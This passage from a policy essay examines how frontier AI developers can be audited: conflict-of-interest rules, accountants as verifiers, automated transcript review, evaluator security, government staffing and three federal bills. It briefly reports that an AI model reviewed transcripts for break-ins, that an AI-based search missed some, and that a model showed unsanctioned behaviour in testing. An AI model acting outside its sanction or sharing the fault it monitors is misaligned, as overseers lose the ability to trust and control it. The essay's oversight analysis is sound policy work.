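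Under a stricter rule in banking, senior examiners who have spent enough time on one American bank may not take paid work from it for a year after leaving the government. A similar rule would deter some people from AI auditing, but a year seems a modest restriction, since evaluators could still move to other developers. It would not address friendships between evaluators and developers' staff, or evaluators' wish to seem reasonable to clever people in their field. Declaring these ties, as METR does, and using more than one evaluator are about the best available remedies.

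Licensed accountants could enlarge the pool of verifiers. AB 1405 lets them follow their profession's own standards in place of some of its requirements. They are good at checking whether a control operated as described, so they could verify much of a developer's compliance with its framework. They would need help to judge whether the framework's tests of a model's biological or hacking abilities were any good.

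Automation might let a small team cover more ground, as Hadfield and Clark hoped. In its wider search for break-ins, Anthropic used a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts and had Claude review those, which is more than any human team could read. But the first search, which also relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts with internet access. A verifier that uses a developer's model to inspect the developer's model also has to consider whether the model doing the inspection has the same fault.

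Adding verifiers also adds places from which secrets can be stolen. METR reported that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with broad access to several frontier companies would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, so developers have a fair reason to insist that evaluators use company equipment.

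### Expertise inside government

Even a system of private verifiers needs public officials who can tell which verifiers are good. Britain has gone furthest in hiring such officials. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it had recruited Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. The institute tests frontier models itself, and Anthropic says the institute reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour while testing Claude Mythos 5. Schmidt's claim that nobody in government could get this right looks weaker now than it did in 2023. But the institute has relied mainly on agreements with developers for access, so in that respect it is more like METR than a bank regulator.

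The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks, but it has fewer people. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists, and its evaluation unit had only 36 in August 2026.

California is further behind. The best available figure is for administering the new register of auditors, not for testing models. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If a specialist costs the state $400,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for roughly 12 to 25 people.

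The law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs from registration fees. If 20 auditors signed up and split an annual bill of $5 million, each would owe $250,000 a year. Accenture could afford that, but a university group or small nonprofit might not be able to, and the state would lose some of the independent experts it most wants. The Legislature could avoid this by paying most of the cost from general tax revenue. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, and the Attorney General's new AI unit also need specialists, and they would be recruiting from the same small pool as the agency.

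Salaries are an obstacle, since no government will match what a frontier developer pays a leading researcher. The British institute suggests that interesting work, public purpose and early access to models can make up some of the difference. Governments also do not need as many staff as the developers. Suppose five companies each release four major models a year, and ten officials spend a month on each model. That comes to 200 person-months, or about 17 people working full time. A competent office for reviewing releases could therefore be quite small, though monitoring how companies use models internally would take many more people.

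### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Commerce already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex, so the regulator would not have to start from nothing.

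Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but its regulator would still need staff able to recognise a model dangerous enough to block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would place heavier demands on officials because it would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. They would have to decide on every such model, including the ambiguous ones, while the developer lost revenue each week. An agency without enough skilled staff would either delay releases or approve whatever the developer's own report supported.

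The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have much the same access as METR's team at Anthropic, but by law rather than by invitation, and their agency could act on what they found. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which someone would have to measure. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months. The government could recruit evaluators in that time, but by then the models would be several generations newer than the ones its first recruits had trained on.
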